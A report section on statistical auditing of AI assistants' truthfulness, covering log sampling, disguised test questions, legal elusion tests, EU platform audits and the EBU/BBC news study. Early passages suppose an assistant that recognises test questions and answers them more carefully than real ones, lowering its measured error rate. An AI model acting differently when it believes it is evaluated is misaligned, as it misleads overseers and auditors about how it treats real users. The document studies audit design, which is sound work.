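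### Logs, disguised questions and new questions

There are three main remedies, and each has different costs:

| Remedy | Privacy | Access | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw answers from real logs | The auditor reads users' conversations | The maker must open its logs | Poor between assistants, whose users ask different things |
| Hide test questions in live traffic | Little intrusion, unless the auditor studies real conversations to copy them | Ordinary accounts may be enough | Good, since every assistant can get the same questions |
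| Replace the questions each round | None | Ordinary accounts are enough | Good within a round, poor between rounds |

Replacing the questions is the cheapest remedy. It stops a developer from training its model on the answers, and the model from finding an old answer key. NewsGuard, and Suzgun and colleagues, already do this by drawing on current false claims and the day's news. But new questions can still look like test questions, and they may be harder or easier than the last set. The jump from 1% to 19% in the firearms test shows how much a score can depend on which items a test includes. A tester can measure the change in difficulty by repeating a few secret questions in every round, though these might leak.

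Disguised questions give an accurate error rate only if the assistant rarely recognises them as tests. Suppose an assistant gives false answers to 2% of ordinary questions but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 6% of the disguised questions, the share recognised in Houston, the measured rate will be 1.9%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate will be 0.8%, and the maker's declared rate of 1% will look correct.

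Making the test questions rare would not solve this. Suppose 1,250 of the month's 2 million questions are tests, and the assistant suspects 80% of the tests and 5% of the real questions. About 99% of its suspicions would be wrong, but it would still take extra care over 1,000 of the 1,250 tests.

The auditor therefore has to measure how well the disguise works. It could repeat Needham's experiment with the disguised questions and a sample of real ones to see whether the model can tell them apart. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring, although a model might detect more than its answers show. Houston's quality division studied real submissions before imitating them, and an AI auditor would likewise have to read some real conversations. Volunteers could help by lending accounts with a normal history, since a new account that asks fifty unrelated factual questions in an hour looks like a test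 to both the model and its maker.

Sampling answers from the logs means the auditor doesn't have to disguise its tests, but this method intrudes most on users' privacy. A sample of 1,250 exposes only 1 in 1,600 of the month's answers, but some will concern illnesses, debts or divorces. The auditor could work on the maker's premises and take away only the verdicts. Removing names and places before the auditor sees the answers would protect users better but could make some claims impossible to check. If that happened to 4% of the sample, 50 answers would have no verdict, about four times the number of false answers expected at a rate of 1%.

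Logs also make assistants hard to compare. Two equally accurate assistants will have different overall rates if one gets more questions about law, just as extra tax questions can raise a single assistant's rate in April. Publishing a rate for each subject would help, although one assistant's legal questions may still be harder than the other's.

### How far log sampling restores the factory's conditions

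When an auditor samples logs at random, a false answer is as likely to be selected as a true one, just as a defective bolt is as likely to be selected as a good one. The model has already given each answer before the auditor selects it, so the selection cannot affect the answer. If the model treated some real conversations as tests and answered them more carefully, those answers still belong in the error rate because real users received them.

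The maker still holds the logs, however, and could alter them before the audit, a problem that an inspector sampling bolts from a crate does not face. As a partial remedy, the maker can publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor then uses random numbers drawn after publication to choose which answers to check. The hash reveals later edits and deletions, but not answers that the maker left out before computing it. To detect those omissions, the auditor needs an independent count of the answers given.

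Unlike a bolt's diameter, the truth of an answer can also change before anyone checks it. "The museum is open on Mondays" may have been true when the AI wrote it on 3 March and false by April. The checker has to establish what was true on the day of the answer and needs any document or picture that the user supplied, but some of that evidence may have disappeared.

A new model has no user logs before its release, so a certification body could test it by replaying real questions from the previous model's logs, with permission. These would look natural because real people wrote them, but the method works best for a single question and answer. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old model's answer and may make no sense after the new model's. The new model might well recognise the test from that mismatch. A certificate issued before release should therefore be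 provisional until the auditor can sample the new model's answers to its own users.

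## Sampling rules already applied to text and online content

Researchers, lawyers and accountants already use samples to judge large amounts of text and online records. They check labelled data, documents discarded in lawsuits and the records of online platforms. A study of news answers by the EBU and the BBC comes closest to a truthfulness audit. The four practices differ widely in sample size and strictness:

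| | Item | Lot | Tolerable rate | Sample | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data annotation | A labelled sentence or review | A batch of labels | 1–2% is good, 3–5% unacceptable | About 90 to 680 on average | An expert |
| Legal review | A document | The discarded documents | None agreed | 1,000 to 2,400 | Lawyers for the side that discarded them |
| EU platform audits | A record, such as a user's complaint | A year's records for one legal duty | 5% in one firm's audits | 5 to 60 | An auditor hired by the platform |
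| EBU and BBC study | An answer about the news | None defined | None | More than 3,000 | Journalists |

### Labels in training data

Developers train and test many AI systems on text that people have labelled by hand, for example by marking every company name in a news article. Klie and colleagues proposed that an expert check each batch of labels by acceptance sampling. If the batch fails, the project can retrain its annotators, clarify their instructions or have the batch relabelled. The project can hold the labels back until they pass, much as a factory can with its goods.

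Klie and colleagues tried two standards. The strict one treats 1% of wrong labels as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, with a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The relaxed one uses 2% and 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. They simulated 1,000 inspections of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already listed. In CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with the names marked, 6.4% of 3,380 sentences contain an error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews marked as positive or negative, 2.0% of 24,799 labels are wrong. The average number of checks was:

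| Dataset and standard | Single plan | Sequential plan with a cap | Estimating the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, strict | 585 | 92 | 803–1,389 |
| CoNLL, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288–443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992–1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260–501 |

The last column gives the number of checks needed to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point under the strict standard, or 2 under the relaxed one. This number is a range because it depends on the error rate the inspector expects. Much of the reduction in checks from acceptance sampling comes from stopping early, especially when a batch is plainly bad. Without early stopping, acceptance sampling may not reduce the number of checks at all. On IMDB under the relaxed standard, the single plan took 305 checks, while an inspector who expected a 2% error rate could have estimated the rate with 260.

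The plans correctly rejected CoNLL almost every time. The results for IMDB under the strict standard were inconclusive, because its 2% rate lies between the acceptable 1% and the unacceptable 3%. The plan (390, 7), which also separates 1% from 3%, would pass such a dataset about 48% of the time, so two honest inspectors could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same labels. An AI maker whose true falsehood rate is 2% would have the same odds of passing.

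A pass is also easy to misread. The consumer's risk is the probability that a bad batch passes, but the paper in one place defines it as the probability that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable rate.

The simulations did not account for a judge's mistakes, because they used the published lists of errors as correct. If a real expert caught every wrong label in IMDB but also flagged 1% of the correct ones, the error rate would appear to be 3%, and the strict plan would reject the dataset at least 90% of the time. Klie and colleagues had not yet tried the method in a live annotation project, where such mistakes would show up. They also caution that errors may depend on the annotator or the text, which is why they counted whole sentences rather than single names.

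### Discarded documents in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. When there are too many to read, lawyers use search terms or ranking software to choose which ones to review, and set aside the rest. In an elusion test, the lawyers draw a random sample from the documents they set aside and find the share that is relevant, which is called the elusion rate.

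A typical sample has 1,000 to 2,400 documents, according to the law firm Sidley's account of a 2023 patent case, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. Lawyers usually get these numbers by choosing 95% confidence and a margin of error of a few percentage points. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, criticises lawyers for using these settings regardless of their data.

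In the Deal Genius case, the company sampled 2,397 of about 660,000 discarded documents and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate implied that about 530 relevant documents remained. The other side then asked for one more search of the same pile, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle such disputes, concluded that the 0.08% might be misleading. He ordered the company to hand over 18 more documents from a further search.

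His order seems sensible, but the 28 documents were poor evidence against the sample. The sample covered only 1 document in 275, so it would have missed all 28 about 90% of the time. Two relevant documents in a sample of that size are compatible with anything from about 70 to 2,000 in the whole pile, so finding another 46 was unsurprising. The sample estimated how many relevant documents remained, and the searches found some of them. A truthfulness auditor likewise needs sampling to estimate how many false statements remain and searches to find them.

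The special master also objected, more persuasively, that the pile contained too many irrelevant documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowers the elusion rate without finding any relevant ones. An AI maker could likewise halve its declared 1% by adding 2 million one-line greetings to the lot.

Lawyers care more about recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. They often estimate it from the elusion sample alone, by dividing the number of documents the reviewers marked as relevant by that number plus the estimated number left behind. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how this can fail. In its invented example, reviewers have read 1 million of 5 million documents, and a second check samples all three groups:

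| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Recall appears to be 76% (250,000 out of 330,000) from the last row alone, but it is 37% (225,000 out of 605,000) with all three rows. Reviewers read most of the missing documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant, and the elusion sample never includes those documents.

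The author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, and he chose numbers that make the gap large. But real reviews have shown gaps of this size too. He cites a 2024 comparison in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. A team of 24 reviewed them using ranking software, and the team's elusion test gave a recall of 100%. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* recounts that recall was only 64% when an expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection. The true figure was certainly far below 100%, but because the sample contained just 73 relevant documents, it could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 74%.

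Across the whole collection, 3% of the documents that the team's process had rejected were relevant, according to Relativity, which makes the software. That is about two-fifths of the rate among all documents, which was 7.3%. The same comparison applies to a filter that checks an assistant's answers before users see them. If 3% of the assistant's draft answers are false and 1% of the answers that pass the filter are false, the filter has missed about a third of the false ones.

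In April 2025, a New Jersey judge rejected the defendant Express Scripts' plan to leave some reviewed documents out of its test and ordered a sample from the full collection, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The judge accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall but did not make it binding. In the Pacific Inpatient Medical case, the *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists the validation method among the disputes that the parties want the court to resolve.

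An AI maker could easily repeat the lawyers' mistake. Suppose software sends suspicious answers to staff before release, and the auditor samples only the answers that the software cleared. The audit would then miss any false answers that the staff approved. The auditor should sample from all the answers users received, whether software or staff cleared them.

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

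The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints, explaining why a post was removed and assessing risks to society. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It divides audit risk into inherent, control and detection risk, a division borrowed from financial auditing.

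The regulation sets no sample size. Auditors must choose, without interference from the platform, a size that keeps the risk of missing a problem low, and justify it in their report. The sample must represent the whole audited period and account for changes to the service, personalised algorithms and groups such as minors. These conditions also suit a truthfulness audit.

The auditor must also state a materiality threshold, the point at which errors would affect the conclusions. It can be a number or a description, and the auditor must set it before starting the tests. The regulation doesn't prescribe a value for the threshold, just as Z1.4 doesn't prescribe the AQL, which is set in the contract.

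The accounting firm EY audited Google's app store, Google Play (Google, 2025). EY set its threshold for material errors at 5% and required a control to work for at least 95% of the year. When EY relied on several controls, or on a control and other evidence, it typically checked 10% of the records, but no fewer than 5 and no more than 25. When it had only one control to test, or tested the records directly, it either checked more records, for example 60, or did other work. If EY found one error in a sample of 25 and considered it random, it checked at least 15 more records. If it considered the error systematic, it concluded at once that the platform had broken the rule.

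The smaller samples cannot show by themselves that the error rate is within a 5% limit. If 2 of 40 records are wrong, a sample of 5 misses both 76% of the time. With thousands of records and a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 25 contains no errors 28% of the time. Allowing one error if the next 15 records are correct raises the chance of passing to 45%. Only the sample of 60, the size in the PCAOB's example, gives reasonable protection.

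EY used small samples to supplement other evidence, as auditors do in a financial audit. It still found material breaches of some duties and gave a negative opinion overall.

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the audit firm BDO, discloses less. Its appendix "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology" describes the kinds of test but gives no sample size, and refers readers to the descriptions of individual tests. Without the sample size and the number of errors, a reader cannot calculate which error rates a positive conclusion rules out.

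The main weakness of the first DSA audits, which appeared in late 2024, was their criteria rather than their sample size. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's criteria for auditing Facebook largely repeated the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven or more violations in a year. EY had agreed beforehand not to give opinions on legal interpretation. If a truthfulness auditor let an AI assistant's developer define a false statement, even a perfect random sample would measure only whether the assistant met the developer's definition.

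Holznagel also found little broad testing. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' reports. One submission can show that the system sends confirmations, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the system fails to send them.

EY and KPMG also declined to judge compliance with provisions that the European Commission was investigating, saying that the Commission might hold contrary evidence. This left 14 provisions unjudged in Facebook's audit. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did judge provisions under investigation and reported serious shortcomings. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes how X then replaced FTI with BDO, which left 10 provisions unjudged for the same reason as EY and KPMG. Whatever X's motive, an auditor that depends on the audited company for next year's contract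 has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The maker of an AI assistant should not be able to choose who audits it, or to exclude answers that people have complained about to regulators.

### The EBU and BBC study as an acceptance plan

In June and July 2025, the broadcasters' journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from the four assistants, according to the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study. DW reports that the broadcasters asked common news questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" ASIS International reports that 45% of the answers had a significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind, including minor ones.

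The study set no tolerable rate or acceptance number, so it could not pass or fail anyone. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the 3,000 answers, or about 600. If the study had set a tolerable rate of 5%, the expected number at that limit would have been about 150.

Many answers shared a question or a team of judges, so they were not independent. Each of the 22 broadcasters accounted for about 136 answers on average. If answers from the same broadcaster had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 7.75, and the 3,000 answers would be equivalent to about 390 independent ones. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which would still leave the rate far above 5%. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the four assistants, taken together, clearly fail the 5% limit on questions like these and by these journalists' standards.

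Reaching that verdict alone would have required far fewer answers. Wald's test of 1% against 5% would fail an assistant with a 20% rate after about 12 randomly chosen answers on average. The large sample was useful for comparing assistants and kinds of error. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but it came mainly from poor sourcing, so it does not show that Gemini stated more falsehoods.

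Comparisons between languages would be less reliable if journalists judged answers only in their own language, as in the AI safety institutes' joint tests.

The broadcasters chose questions about the news, so their results can't establish a maker's overall falsehood rate. Suppose that 2% of the invented assistant's answers concern the news and that 20% of those are false. These false answers add 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The maker's declared rate of 1% is still correct if about 0.6% of the assistant's other answers are false. Even the 20% might not apply to the assistant's news answers, because its users may ask easier or harder questions than the broadcasters did.

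Repeating the same questions can still reveal a trend. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the overall figure was 45%. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Regular rounds with a stated limit would begin to resemble Z1.4's continuing series of lots.

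### A proposal to apply Z1.4 to AI agents

In *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, posted on tianpan.co in July 2026, Tian Pan proposed applying Z1.4 to the work of AI agents. The post is mainly about pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). It cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of the pull requests written by agents had no recorded review. Pan argues that teams should follow a stated sampling plan instead of reviewing "what looks important", and calls the mapping from factories to agents "almost embarrassingly direct".

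In Pan's scheme, a lot is a batch of similar work from one process, such as a week's routine software updates. The team chooses a separate AQL for each kind of output, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If a batch fails, people review the rest of it and look back at the agent's recent work.

This is a practitioner's view, without trial results, but parts of it are convincing. A team can hold code changes back until the batch passes and review every change if the batch fails. Rejection also has a real consequence because the team controls the agents and suffers the damage from bad code. None of these conditions holds for a chatbot's answers to the public.

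The statistics apply less directly than Pan suggests. The post begins with a team whose agents opened 40 pull requests in a week. For a lot of that size and an AQL of 1%, the normal level II plan in Z1.4 is to inspect 13 changes and accept the batch if none is found defective. If 4 of the 40 changes are defective, ten times the AQL, the batch still passes 19% of the time, or 49% if reviewers notice only half of the defects they look at. Reading all 40 would be more sensible if any of them could do serious harm.

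The post also gets the effect of reviewing a fixed percentage backwards, which is to check too little of small batches and too much of large ones. A 10% rule selects 320 items from a lot of 3,200, where Pan's own figure is 125. Pan also recommends quoting an AQL and the defect rate found in samples to show that a review policy "survives an audit", but ISO warns against using AQL plans to verify a declared quality level.

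Cameron, writing about legal review, raises a more basic objection to applying sampling rules directly to generated text. Cameron argues that statistical validation works for yes-or-no labels but has no equivalent for summaries, chronologies and other generated text, because there is no answer key to test them against. A truthfulness auditor can partly avoid this problem by judging each answer or claim as true or false. This works for checking the date of a meeting, but much less well for a chronology that gets every date right and omits a key meeting.

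Even yes-or-no judgements can change. In the Redgrave study, the authors showed the expert an AI system's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. He changed his mind about 10 of them and moved 6 more to "borderline". If the AI was right about those 10, he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents in his sample. But no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected him or only persuaded him. A supplier's claims about a bolt don't change an inspector's gauge reading, but an AI's argument may change a fact-checker's verdict, so the auditor should record that verdict before the fact-checker reads the argument.
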